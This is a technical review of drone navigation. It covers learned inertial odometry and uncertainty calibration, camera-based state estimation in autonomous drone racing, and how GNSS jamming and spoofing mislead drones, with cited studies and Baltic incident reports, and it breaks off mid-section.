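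On the test recordings, the resulting covariance was slightly cautious on average, with only 0.30% of the errors exceeding a limit that 1% should exceed. But all of these errors came from one recording, in which the person rolled around on a chair, a motion absent from the training data. With about 60,000 samples in total, about 180 errors exceeded the limit. At five samples a second, a recording of three to seven minutes contains 900 to 2,100 samples. The covariance was therefore badly overconfident on that recording, where between 9% and 20% of the errors exceeded the limit.

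### From pedestrians to racing drones

Drones have no stride for a network to learn from, so Cioffi, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Learned Inertial Odometry for Autonomous Drone Racing*, gave their network half a second of gyroscope readings and commanded rotor thrust. On a race track, at up to 70 km/h, the position error was 0.56 m, compared with 1.21 m for TLIO and 47 m and 98 m for two standard camera-based estimators. When they replaced the network with a physics formula based on the commanded thrust, the error rose to 10.1 m, even though they gave the formula the true attitude and velocity.

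This network outputs no covariance. Instead, the filter uses a standard deviation of 1 cm for every displacement, which the researchers chose based on the error they expected. At 70 km/h a drone covers 9.7 m in half a second, so 1 cm is an error of about 0.1%. That may be reasonable on the training track, but on any other track the filter would give a bad output the same high weight.

Cioffi and colleagues state that their method cannot generalise to trajectories it has not seen in training. They point out that racing teams and operators of routine inspection flights know the route in advance. However, a drone may have to leave its usual route to avoid an obstacle or deal with a fault, when losing an accurate estimate would be especially risky.

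They suggested that predicting displacements in the drone's own frame, the body frame, might help. Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen (2026), in *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry*, did this and gave the network the torques that turn the drone. The original method rotates the readings into a fixed world frame, where a northbound turn looks different from an identical eastbound one, so the network can memorise the headings of the training track. When the researchers rotated recorded racing flights by 90 degrees, the original network's velocity error rose from 0.34 to 5.8 m/s, while the body-frame networks were unaffected.

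On five unfamiliar trajectories from the Blackbird dataset, changing the frame alone cut the average position error from 9.0 to 6.6 m. Adding torques calculated from the gyroscope reduced it only slightly further, to 6.5 m, which is unsurprising because the network already received the gyroscope readings.

Torques calculated from the rotor signals helped much more. When the researchers shuffled these torques between windows of the same flight, the gain disappeared, so the rotor signals appear to contain information about speed, possibly because the rotors must counteract aerodynamic forces that grow with airspeed. The researchers haven't verified this explanation. If it is right, wind could reduce the benefit, because it changes a drone's airspeed without changing its speed over the ground. All the test flights were indoors.

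Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen then withheld whole trajectory shapes from training, using four public datasets. The table compares the original method with the extended one, using rotor-based torques.

| Dataset and withheld shapes | Velocity error, original → extended (m/s) | Position error, original → extended (m) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-IO, patterned flights | 1.08 → 0.46 | 14.6 → 2.9 |
| NeuroBEM, circles | 0.78 → 0.52 | 2.4 → 1.2 |
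| NeuroBEM, figure-eights and time-optimal paths | 1.11 → 0.72 | 4.1 → 2.8 |
| NanoBench, figure-eights, stars and trefoils | 0.61 → 0.57 | 1.9 → 1.8 |
| NanoBench, circles, ovals and helixes | 0.56 → 0.47 | 1.3 → 1.6 |
| TII-RATM racing drone, ellipse | 5.73 → 2.19 | 5.0 → 8.4 |
| TII-RATM racing drone, figure-eight | 6.55 → 1.84 | 10.4 → 9.6 |
| TII-RATM racing drone, race track | 8.46 → 4.81 | 16.9 → 20.0 |

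The extended method had a lower velocity error in all eight tests but a lower position error in only five. A lower velocity error doesn't guarantee a lower position error, because position error depends on how velocity errors accumulate over time. A steady velocity error of 0.2 m/s produces a position error of 6 m after 30 seconds, whereas a 2 m/s error that reverses direction every second never produces a position error of more than 2 m.

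On the racing drone, the extended method's position error was 1.2 m on familiar shapes but between 8.4 and 20 m on withheld ones, so the problem is far from solved. Each of these tests had only six training flights, so more data might help. Errors in flight could also be larger than those in the table, because the researchers shifted and rotated each estimated path to fit the true one before measuring the error.

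### Checking the stated uncertainty

The extended method also trains on the mean squared error and outputs no covariance. For estimators that do report one, the standard check is the normalised estimation error squared (NEES):

NEES = eᵀ·P⁻¹·e

Here e is the difference between the estimate and the truth, and P is the stated covariance. The formula is the same as for the normalised square in an innovation gate, but it uses the true error instead of the innovation, so engineers can calculate the NEES only in tests where they know the truth. An error of 0.2 m/s on one axis, with a stated standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, gives a NEES of 4. For three axes and a correct covariance, the average is 3 and the median is 2.37, and higher values mean overconfidence.

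In *VeloBins*, Azhari, Lee and colleagues (2026) train the uncertainty without the negative log-likelihood loss. They divide the possible velocities on each axis into 512 bins, and the network assigns a probability to each bin. The mean of this distribution is the estimated velocity, and its variance is the stated uncertainty. The training target is a bell curve centred on the true velocity. Its standard deviation equals the network's current error, so windows with larger errors get wider targets.

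On 63 test flights from the same four datasets, the median NEES was 3.08, so the stated variances would have to be about 30% larger to bring the median to its ideal value. But only 73% of updates fell inside the 95% bounds, compared with 61% for a baseline that outputs velocity and variance directly. The remaining 27% is more than five times the 5% that should fall outside the bounds.

The stated variance must be much further off at some moments than at others, because a uniform 30% shortfall would still leave about nine in ten updates inside. The overlap between windows probably contributes. As in TLIO, the network uses a second of readings and updates the filter 20 times a second, but Azhari and colleagues pass its variance to the filter without rescaling it. They also use no innovation gate.

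They then tested training that uses only the mean of the distribution, which leaves the variance unconstrained. For example, a network that assigns all probability to zero velocity has the same mean as one that gives equal probability to +10 and −10 m/s, but their variances are 0 and 100 m²/s². The position and velocity errors below are for the TII-RATM racing drone, and the last column covers all four datasets.

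| Training method | Network's velocity error (m/s) | Velocity error after filtering (m/s) | Position error after filtering (m) | Updates inside 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct output of velocity and variance | 0.206 | 0.157 | 0.82 | 61% |
| Bins, trained on the mean only | 0.173 | 0.532 | 5.21 | 49% |
| Bins, trained on the mean and the spread | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.39 | 73% |

Training on the mean alone made the network more accurate than the baseline, but the position error was six times as large. The network's variance was so wide that the filter gave its velocities almost no weight, relied on the IMU, and drifted. The filter's velocity error was three times that of the network alone.

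Azhari and colleagues say that underconfidence is preferable to overconfidence, which can make a filter diverge. That is reasonable for a drone with several good sensors, because giving one of them too little weight does little harm. But in this test the network was the only source of corrections, and the most underconfident version had by far the largest position error.

Ko and Shafieezadeh train the covariance of the whole filter, which has an unscented Kalman filter at its core. They note that if training considers only the mean squared error, the stated covariance can shrink towards zero without penalty. They therefore add a loss for each state variable that resembles the Gaussian loss but replaces e²/σ² with c·ln(1 + e²/(c·σ²)), where c is a constant. This prevents a few extreme errors from dominating training, but it also makes rare, large errors widen the stated uncertainty less, which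 is a drawback for safety.

Ko and Shafieezadeh's filter reduced the average position error by 22.4% and the velocity error by 34.3% compared with the standard unscented filter on the eleven recorded drone flights described earlier. Its NEES was also closest to the ideal among the filters that report a covariance. Its 95% regions had 91% coverage, compared with 73% for VeloBins, but its task was easier in one respect because it received measurements of three quantities at each step, while VeloBins had to infer velocity from the IMU and rotor signals.

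NEES has a weakness as a score because multiplying the covariance by a suitable constant always brings the average to the ideal value, even if the covariance is still too small in one direction and too large in another. In *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026) recommend strictly proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score only to an estimator whose stated distribution matches the real one.

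One such rule, the logarithmic score, is the negative log-likelihood again, used here to test an estimator instead of training it. It combines NEES with a penalty for a large covariance. Rønning and colleagues give the example of a robot whose position estimate is always wrong by 2 cm. Its root mean square error is 2 cm whatever uncertainty it reports. Its logarithmic score, where lower is better, is 2.1 if it reports a standard deviation of 2 cm and 49 if it reports 2 mm.

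They applied this approach to four hand-designed filters, none with a neural network, on 67 ground-based recordings. The filters used lidar, mostly combined with an IMU. On the easier recordings, three of them had typical position errors below 0.3 m, which would not have raised concern. But across the study, the stated covariances were between a hundred and ten million times too small. The filters treated thousands of laser points in each scan as independent, although errors in calibration, timing or the map shift all the points together. This is the same mistake as treating overlapping windows as independent.

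Rønning and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require the true position. If two estimators disagree by more than their combined covariances allow, at least one of them is probably overconfident. Agreement doesn't rule out overconfidence, because errors that both estimators share cancel out when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Two networks that use the same IMU would therefore be a poor choice for this check, and an inertial estimator paired with a satellite receiver would be better.

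### Does better average accuracy make an estimator safer?

Better average accuracy does not guarantee a safer estimator. Accuracy still matters for safety, because an error in the estimate takes the drone off course even when the filter reports its uncertainty correctly. Accuracy and calibration can also improve together, as they did for VeloBins and for Ko and Shafieezadeh.

One reason is that an average can improve while most results get worse. Gu and Zou (2026), in *Differentiable Filtering for Inertial Odometry*, trained a pedestrian network in two stages, the second of which adjusted its displacement and covariance to improve the filter's final position. Its mean position error was 1.70 m, 13.2% lower than TLIO's 1.96 m, but its error was higher than TLIO's on nine of the fifteen test recordings. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 0.92 m better to 0.29 m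 worse. The second stage might still improve safety if it reduced the error on the recordings where TLIO did worst. We can't tell that from the mean, and fifteen recordings are too few to learn much about rare failures.

The choice of test flights can also change which method ranks higher. On familiar Blackbird trajectories, the original racing method had an average position error of 0.93 m, compared with 1.38 m for the extended version. On unfamiliar trajectories, the error was 9.0 m for the original and 6.5 m for the extended version. A benchmark made up of familiar flights would therefore rank the original higher, even though it is less accurate when the drone leaves its usual route.

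A more accurate network doesn't always produce a more accurate path, even on familiar data. Liu and colleagues found that giving their network a longer stretch of readings reduced its average error per window but did not reliably improve the path. The errors became more alike from one window to the next, so they cancelled out less.

The most useful safety test would check whether the stated covariance grows when a drone flies in a way its network has not learned. None of these drone studies reports that test. Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen withheld whole trajectory shapes, but their network outputs no covariance. Azhari and colleagues measured NEES, but pooled all 63 flights. The closest evidence is still from the pedestrian on the rolling chair, where the covariance did not grow enough to match the error.

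## Racing drones that locate themselves by camera

When a drone estimates its position from its IMU, the estimate drifts until something outside the aircraft corrects it. In autonomous drone racing, the corrections come from the gates, which are square frames whose sizes and positions are stored in the drone's memory. The drone finds a gate in its camera image and calculates its own position from how the gate appears. It has to do this quickly because at 100 km/h, an estimate that is 50 milliseconds late places the drone 1.4 m behind its true position, and the gate openings in the A2RL championship in Abu Dhabi are only 1.5 m wide.

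For the April 2025 championship, the organisers gave every team the same type of drone, with one forward-facing camera and an IMU. The indoor track had eleven gates, and each race was two laps. Teams could not use an external tracking system or take precise measurements of the track. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. Its fastest run took 16.56 seconds, with a top speed of 28.2 m/s (102 km/h).

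MonoRace also beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The official results list no finishing time for any of the three pilots in their heats against MonoRace, and none for MonoRace in the final, so the final is weak evidence about speed. In the earlier rounds, MonoRace finished in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the human pilots who finished their heats that day took between 19 and 24 seconds.

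### From image to motor command

MonoRace uses one neural network to find the gates and another to fly the drone. Engineers wrote everything in between by hand.

1. The camera takes 90 images a second. The software uses the current state estimate to predict where the nearest gates will appear, and cuts out that part of the image.
2. A network called GateNet marks every pixel that belongs to a gate. Its training set had seven synthetic images for every real one.
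3. A line-finding algorithm fits straight lines to the edges of the marked area. The intersections of these lines are the candidate gate corners, so a ragged or incomplete outline does little harm. The software compares the candidates with the predicted corners and discards any that don't fit the overall pattern.
4. A geometric calculation called perspective-n-point (PnP) finds the camera position and attitude from which the known gates would produce those corners. It needs at least four corners, which can come from two gates.
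5. An EKF combines the PnP result with the IMU readings.
6. The control network takes the state estimate and the positions of the next gates, and outputs a command for each of the four motors 500 times a second. It has three layers of 64 units, small enough to run on the flight controller's own processor.

The filter doesn't take its measurement uncertainty from a network. A hand-written formula gives the variance of each position coordinate in square metres as

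σ² = 0.02·d² / (N_c²·N_g)

where d is the distance to the gate in metres, N_c is the number of corners and N_g is the number of gates. Eight corners on one gate 5 m away give a standard deviation of 0.09 m, and four corners on a gate 10 m away give 0.35 m. Doubling the number of corners halves the stated error, whereas averaging twice as many independent errors would reduce it by only 29%. Extra corners may also improve the geometry, but one blurred image can shift all of them together, and the formula doesn't account for blur.

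The control network receives no measure of uncertainty. Bahnam and colleagues say that it treats the state estimate as perfect, so it cannot slow down when the estimate becomes doubtful. Its training simulator also did not accurately model the vision system's errors. It predicted lap times well but was less useful for predicting crashes.

The state estimate also determines where the software looks for gates, so a large error could make it search the wrong part of the image. The researchers compared ways of reducing the image to a size the network could process, using recordings of the three fastest successful flights. Their method found 36% more corners than shrinking the whole image. Always using the centre of the image made the filter diverge on one of the three flights. Even with the best method, only 963 of the 1,620 images from the fastest flight contained enough corners for a PnP calculation.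 For the other 41%, the drone relied on its IMU.

Like PX4, the filter matches each late measurement to the time it was taken, then reapplies the IMU readings that have arrived since. In a simulation with images 17 milliseconds late, this gave a position error of 0.10 m, compared with 0.29 m when the filter treated each image as current.

### When acceleration exceeds the sensor's range

The racing drone's accelerometer can measure up to 16 g. The rotors produce up to 7 g in hard manoeuvres, and vibration pushes the total past the limit. When the sensor saturates, its output becomes erratic instead of staying at 16 g, which makes saturation hard to recognise from the readings alone.

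The filter's sensor model treats each accelerometer reading as the true acceleration plus a slowly changing offset and a little noise. This is wrong when the accelerometer saturates. The innovation gate, which rejects measurements that differ too much from the filter's prediction, offers no direct protection because the filter uses the accelerometer readings to make that prediction. An error of 5 g lasting a tenth of a second adds 4.9 m/s to the estimated speed. A tenth of a second later, the position estimate is 0.7 m off. The filter may then reject correct camera measurements because they disagree with its prediction.

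Bahnam and colleagues solved this with a physical model of the drone, which calculates acceleration from rotor speeds and airspeed. When the smoothed sensor reading differs from the model by more than 22 m/s² (2.2 g), the filter uses the model's acceleration instead. It also increases its uncertainty estimates for position and attitude, which gives camera measurements more influence.

The controller that won the time trial flew seven times. Two of its four flights without this correction ended in crashes caused by saturation, while all three flights with it succeeded. In a sample this small, both crashes would have fallen among the four uncorrected flights 29% of the time even if the correction made no difference. Recorded data from a crash provide better evidence. When the researchers ran the corrected filter on these data, it correctly showed the drone on course to hit the gate, and its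 predicted gate positions matched the camera images. The uncorrected estimate had drifted from the true path.

The threshold of 22 m/s² leaves some errors uncorrected. An error of 20 m/s² would not trigger the switch, but it would add 2 m/s to the estimated speed in a tenth of a second. A much lower threshold could cause false alarms, because the model is also imperfect. On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes fell outside the range that the model gives when its parameters vary by 30%, and a 30% error at 7 g is 21 m/s², just below the current threshold.

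The correction also assumes that the model is right whenever it disagrees with the accelerometer by more than the threshold. That is sensible for an intact drone in a hard turn. But if a propeller breaks, the real thrust may fall well below the model's value, and the filter could discard a correct accelerometer reading in favour of a wrong prediction. The paper reports no test of this case.

### Corrupted images and a moving camera

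The drone's original camera cables bent under high thrust and picked up electrical interference from nearby hardware. In ten recorded flights, between 8% and 75% of the images were corrupted, with coloured bars, outdated pixels or shifted sections. Two of these flights ended in crashes. The camera failed completely in one. In the other, 75% of the images were corrupted, and the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

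MonoRace completed both laps with half its images corrupted. GateNet didn't detect gates in the damaged areas, corner matching removed inconsistent points, and the filter rejected positions too far from its prediction. An occasional good image was enough to correct the drift.

The camera interference occurred mainly during high acceleration along the drone's vertical axis, which also saturated the accelerometer, so both sensors were exposed to a common-cause failure. The saturation correction relied more on the camera just when the interference was most likely to corrupt the image. The team later fixed the cables, but this removed only part of the problem because motion blur also tends to be worst in fast manoeuvres.

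Impacts and repairs also changed the angle of the camera, which sat on a flexible mount. An error of two degrees shifts the apparent position of a gate 10 m away by 0.35 m. After a crash or repair, the team flew a lap with a slower controller, then searched for the camera angles that made the predicted gates best overlap those in the images. In a test on real flight data, the search started with an error of two degrees on each axis and ended within about one degree of a separate calibration. The method relies on a correct gate map, so an error in the map could produce a wrong camera angle.

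### Why visual-inertial odometry was not enough

Unlike MonoRace, several of its competitors used VIO. VIO adds up small movements between images, so its errors accumulate, and fast flight makes them worse by blurring the images. Novák, Petrlík and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on an outdoor track with five gates in *Onboard UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems*. Their team from the Czech Technical University was among the final four of 210 entrants in the 2025 A2RL.

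At speeds of up to 10 m/s, visual-inertial odometry (VIO) alone had a position error of 16.7 m, measured against precise satellite positioning. The gate detector alone had an average error of 0.61 m, but its largest error was 7.2 m. Combining the two reduced the average to 0.54 m and the maximum to 1.5 m. The VIO error would probably have been lower with loop closure, which corrects drift when a drone recognises a place it has already visited. The researchers had turned loop closure off because it makes the position estimate jump, which can disturb the controller.

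Their filter estimates the drift in the VIO position. Whenever the camera sees a gate, the filter compares the gate-based position with the VIO position and updates its estimates of the drift's size and growth rate. Between gates, it keeps applying the correction but gradually reduces the estimated drift rate, because an old rate soon becomes misleading. The filter takes roll and pitch from the IMU because even a small delay in the camera data makes these angles wrong in a fast turn.

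*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from the Korean university KAIST, which came third in the 2025 time trial. A neural network finds the four inner corners of each gate, PnP computes the drone's position from them, and a Kalman filter uses that position to correct the VIO drift. Across eight flights, the correction reduced the mean position error from 1.04 m to 0.56 m.

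Those figures are uncertain because the team had no independent record of the true path. It reconstructed the path afterwards with a program called MAPLAB, using data from the same camera and IMU. KAIST later tested MAPLAB against a motion-capture system on a different set of racing flights and found an average error of 0.49 m. The correction probably helped, since the VIO path visibly drifted away from the gates, but the remaining error could be noticeably larger or smaller than 0.56 m.

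The KAIST drone completed two laps at a peak speed of 12 m/s. In the final, the team raised the speed limit to 14 m/s without testing it first. The drone finished the first lap a second faster than before, then hit the twelfth gate of the run during a sharp turn. Its average distance from the planned path had grown from 0.35 to 0.46 m. The paper doesn't say whether the estimator or the controller caused the crash.

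Azhari and colleagues point out that a system that relies on gates, like MonoRace, cannot correct its drift when no gate is in view, and that a system built on VIO needs visible texture in its surroundings. Plain curtains surrounded much of the Abu Dhabi track. KAIST therefore planned its turns to keep gates in view. The team also used short camera exposures to reduce blur for VIO, but the darker images made gates harder to detect. The detector was unreliable at the venue until the team trained it on new images from the hall.

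### Rejecting or reweighting doubtful detections

For the second season, in January 2026, KAIST replaced both VIO and PnP with ADR-VINS, a filter that Azhari, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robust Tightly-Coupled Filter-Based Monocular Visual-Inertial State Estimation and Graph-Based Evaluation*. The filter predicts where each gate corner should appear in the image and corrects its estimate using the difference between the predicted and detected positions. Two visible corners are enough for a useful correction. On one difficult recorded flight, the position error was 0.21 m when the filter required at least two corners, 0.23 m when it required four and 0.39 m when it required six, because the stricter requirements discarded partial views of a gate.

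The researchers also compared three ways of handling doubtful corners on the 2026 competition track. When the filter gave every detection equal weight, its estimate soon drifted outside the track. With a chi-squared test, an innovation gate based on the normalised square, the estimate was slightly more stable but still drifted badly in places. It stayed close to the reference path only with reweighting, which keeps a doubtful measurement but gives it less influence. This method takes the square root of the normalised square to get e, the innovation in standard deviations. If e exceeds a chosen limit τ, the filter multiplies the stated measurement variance R by e/τ.

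Rejection can fail because a large innovation can come from an error in either the measurement or the estimate. Suppose the filter assigns a variance of 0.04 m² (a standard deviation of 0.2 m) to both its prediction and the measurement, and the two differ by 1.2 m, which is 4.2 standard deviations of the innovation. The table shows the position error after one update, using τ = 2 for the reweighting.

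| Response | Error if the measurement was wrong | Error if the estimate was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept fully | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| Reject beyond three standard deviations | 0 m | 1.20 m |
| Reweight | 0.38 m | 0.82 m |

Rejecting a measurement that disagrees with the estimate removes all of the error a wrong measurement would add, but it corrects none of the existing error when the measurement is right. It also tends to lead to further wrong rejections, because the next correct measurement will disagree with the estimate just as much. With reweighting, three correct measurements in a row reduce the error from 1.2 to 0.41 m, and ADR-VINS can receive three images in about 35 milliseconds. On a track where the drone has only 0.55 m of clearance on each side of a gate, based on the 0.4 m drone width that Novák and colleagues give, rejecting correct measurements can cause a crash just as accepting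 wrong ones can.

Reweighting works best when false detections are scattered, because their effects partly cancel. In the same example, three false measurements that agree with one another would shift a correct estimate by 0.79 m. Reweighting also gives little protection when the prediction is very uncertain, such as after the drone has gone a long time without detecting a racing gate. If the prediction variance is 1 m² and the measurement variance is still 0.04 m², a false reading 10 m away moves the estimate by 8.4 m. A three-sigma outlier test would reject that reading.

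Before reweighting, ADR-VINS discards any detected gate whose centre is 75 pixels or more from its predicted position, whose apparent size is very different from that expected, or which is more than 15 m away. MonoRace also combines several checks, and its final one is unusually loose. With four corners, it accepts a position up to 16 times the filter's overall stated standard deviation from the prediction. MonoRace's success with rejection therefore doesn't contradict KAIST's result, because earlier checks remove most of the bad corners.

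The evidence for reweighting is promising but limited. Azhari and colleagues plot the paths from the three-way comparison but give no error figures. They also calculated the reference path from the same corner detections, using the reweighting filter's output as a starting point. That could favour the reweighting version, though probably not enough to explain an estimate that left the track.

On ten recorded flights with motion-capture data, ADR-VINS as a whole had an average position error of 0.14 m. KAIST's version of the MonoRace method had an error of 0.41 m on the same flights. That version did not use the outer corners of each gate or MonoRace's own detector, so the comparison does not test the complete MonoRace system.

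### What a known track shows about flight elsewhere

The races show that a light drone can estimate its state at 100 km/h without satellite navigation or external tracking, using cheap sensors that sometimes fail. They also show the value of checking a network's output against known geometry. The corners derived from GateNet's output have to match a gate of known shape, so the software can discard many of the network's mistakes before they reach the filter.

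That advantage depends on the gates. MonoRace and the other systems described here need a map of the gates, and MonoRace's corner detection also relies on their rectangular shape. A drone inspecting a bridge or delivering a parcel may have no landmarks of known size, and a mapped landmark may have moved or be out of sight. Even the same kind of gate can be hard to recognise in a new building, as KAIST found with its detector.

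Racing also tolerates map errors unusually well. If a gate stands half a metre from its mapped position, a drone looking only at that gate will estimate its own position half a metre wrong in the same direction. It can still fly through the centre because it has measured its position relative to the gate correctly. A drone that uses the same landmark to find a landing pad elsewhere would miss the pad by half a metre. Successful laps are therefore weak evidence of absolute accuracy. Azhari and colleagues note that MonoRace's evaluation compared the filter with its own PnP measurements, which can hide errors common to both.

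A race also rewards speed more than reliability. Teams could make repeated attempts in the time trial, and only the fastest counted. MonoRace's most reliable controller took about 23 seconds and failed on five of its 43 flights, a success rate of 88.4%. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of these failures to development or hardware problems, but a delivery service could not accept a failure rate close to that. MonoRace also could not detect other aircraft, and in the four-drone race it flew into another team's drone while lapping it.

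In the 2026 season, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat TII Racing's autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). According to the news agency Bernama, the deciding race ended when the drone hit a gate and failed to recover. The TII Racing drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.03 seconds.

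## Satellite-navigation interference and drones led off course

The racing drones could fly without satellite navigation (GNSS) because they had a map of the gates. Most outdoor drones have no such landmarks and rely on GNSS for their absolute position. A receiver calculates that position by comparing the arrival times of signals from satellites about 20,000 km away (WTOP News, *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*, 2026). The signals are weak when they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing).

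### What jamming and spoofing do to the estimate

Under jamming, the receiver stops providing a position. The filter continues with its IMU and any other sensors, and its estimate drifts. A one-degree attitude error alone causes 8.6 m of position error after ten seconds and about 310 m after a minute. A well-calibrated filter raises its reported uncertainty as the estimate drifts, so the drone can detect that its position estimate is becoming unreliable and respond.

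Under spoofing, the receiver keeps reporting normal-looking positions. The filter uses each one as a measurement and keeps its covariance small. The drone's position estimate is then wrong, but its estimated uncertainty is low.

| | Jamming | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's output | No position | A plausible but false position |
| Position error | Grows as the other sensors drift | Follows the false signal |
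| Stated uncertainty | Grows | Stays small |
| Drone's likely response | Use other sensors, slow down or land | None, unless another sensor disagrees |

A drone may encounter both jamming and spoofing in one flight. After jamming, the innovation gate is wide, so the filter may accept a false position that it would normally reject. A safer design uses GNSS again only after a second sensor confirms the position.

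### From a false position to a wrong path

Suppose a drone is hovering over a fixed point when its reported position begins to drift east at 0.5 m/s. The drift is slow enough to pass the gate, so the estimated position drifts east too. The path controller compares the estimate with the target and commands the drone to fly west to correct the apparent error. The drone moves west at about 0.5 m/s while its estimate shows an almost steady hover, and after a minute it is 30 m from its target.

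Yoon, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Resilient UAV*, simulated a drone flying to the coordinates (10, 10) while a false GPS signal added 100 to each coordinate. The drone's position estimate settled at (10, 10), as if it had arrived, but its true position approached (−90, −90).

This version of the estimator had no gate or detector. The offset was about 3,000 times the standard deviation of the simulated GPS noise, so any ordinary gate would have rejected it. The simulation is therefore good evidence of what happens after a filter accepts a false position, but it doesn't test how easily a filter would accept one.

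### A controlled capture and a disputed one

The strongest evidence that false GPS signals can lead a real drone off course comes from an experiment in June 2012, when a University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys took control of a small helicopter drone during an outdoor test in New Mexico. The signals indicated that the hovering drone was climbing, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over before it reached the ground. The researchers knew both the false position and the drone's real movement, so the cause is clear. But they tested only one civilian drone, which had no learned estimator, so the experiment doesn't show how often spoofing would succeed against aircraft with other sensors or better checks.

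Iran's account of its capture of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011 is much weaker evidence. Iranian officials said their forces brought the aircraft down electronically, and an Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that false GPS positions made it land in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran displayed a largely intact aircraft, which fits a controlled landing but doesn't rule out a gentle descent after a fault. Neither government has released flight data that would show what brought the drone down.

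### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

In March 2026, drones came down in all three Baltic states within roughly 48 hours while Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that one exploded in Latvia and another crashed in Lithuania after crossing Belarus. A third hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 km from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. On 7 May, a drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*). On 11 November, at least four more strayed into Baltic airspace (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

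Ukrainian officials apologised and said Russian electronic interference had sent the drones off course, WTOP News reports. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said Russia was "deliberately" redirecting them. A Polish news report, Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*, attributes the same claim to Ukrainian intelligence. Russia accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover for its attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*.

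ERR News reports in *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) that Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 drones on 12 days that year, most of them in Estonian airspace for only minutes. Six came down in Estonia, including one that a NATO jet shot down. Herem believed that the drones had entered by accident, and said possible causes included human or technical errors in their settings and Russian electronic or physical air defence. He said that nobody could give a substantiated explanation for the drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after flying over Lithuania and Latvia.

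The most specific evidence about spoofing comes from Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator. He said that Russia had increased the number of spoofing antennas in its Kaliningrad exclave from three in early 2025 to 36, and that they could falsify GPS signals up to 450 km away. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* adds that Moscow has frequently denied such accusations. Kuliesius also described side effects on civilians, such as online bus timetables in the Lithuanian city of Klaipėda that stop working when interference surges.

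The 450 km figure is a poor guide to the range at which these drones would meet interference. According to Ziarul de Gardă's *Un oficial din Lituania avertizează că Rusia poate falsifica semnalele GPS*, a Moldovan version of the Reuters story, the regulator estimated the range from disturbances in the position broadcasts that aircraft send for air traffic surveillance. An airliner at 10 km altitude has a radio horizon of about 410 km, whereas a drone at 100 m has a horizon of about 40 km, plus a little for the height of the transmitter. Auvere is also more than 500 km from Kaliningrad, although the regulator's map shows the interference reaching across Estonia. Finnish authorities have reported other Russian electronic-warfare bases around the Gulf of Finland, according to Forsal, and these are a more likely source of interference near Ust-Luga.

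Simple jamming could also produce diversions of this size. A drone that cruises at 50 m/s and flies 100 km without a position fix will end up 20 km off course if the crosswind has changed by 10 m/s since its last fix. That is a large part of the distance between Ust-Luga and Auvere. Investigators therefore can't tell from a crash site whether Russia jammed the drone, spoofed it by accident while defending a port, or steered it on purpose. They might be able to tell from a flight log that recorded the satellite positions alongside readings from an independent sensor. Herem said only that the surviving parts had not disproved Ukraine's account.

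Russia is unlikely to be routinely steering Ukrainian drones into Estonia. The Finnish military estimated that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland in a single week in March, while Estonia counted 39 incursions in the whole year. Estonian radars detect drones below 100 m only intermittently, so the true count may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to suggest routine steering. There is strong evidence of widespread interference in the region, and it probably caused at least some diversions. The claim that Russia deliberately aimed drones at NATO territory remains unproven. Ukraine has not said which navigation software the drones carried, so it is unknown whether learned components played a role.

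### Can a learned planner compensate for a false position?

A planner chooses a route from the state estimate, the goal and whatever the drone's sensors detect nearby. A camera or lidar measures obstacles relative to the drone, so a learned planner can still steer around a tree when the drone's estimated position is wrong. But it uses that estimate to calculate the direction to the goal, so it will continue towards the wrong place. The drone also needs its absolute position to avoid mapped hazards and no-fly zones. If the estimate is off by 50 m, the drone will steer around a point 50 m away from a mapped mast instead of the mast itself. In simulations published in 2025, false satellite positions could still mislead a drone that combined PX4 with a learned obstacle-avoidance system.

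More training can't teach a planner to correct a false satellite position if its other inputs don't contain the information needed to detect the error. A drone at point A and a drone at point B with a false position of A both give their planners the same position. If their other inputs also match, any planner, learned or hand-written, will give both drones the same command, which will be wrong for at least one of them if they need different commands.

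The planner can distinguish the two cases only if another input differs, such as a camera image that shows a river at B and a road at A. A network trained on enough such conflicts might learn to give the camera more weight. It would then estimate position inside the planner, where engineers would have no innovation to log and no covariance to check. Putting the camera measurement into the estimator lets engineers see the disagreement and corrects the position for every other component too.

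### Checking satellite positions against other sensors

The simplest check uses the innovations that the filter already calculates for each satellite position. Yoon and colleagues add up the normalised squares of these innovations in a running total T, which fades with time:

T_new = δ·T_old + normalised square

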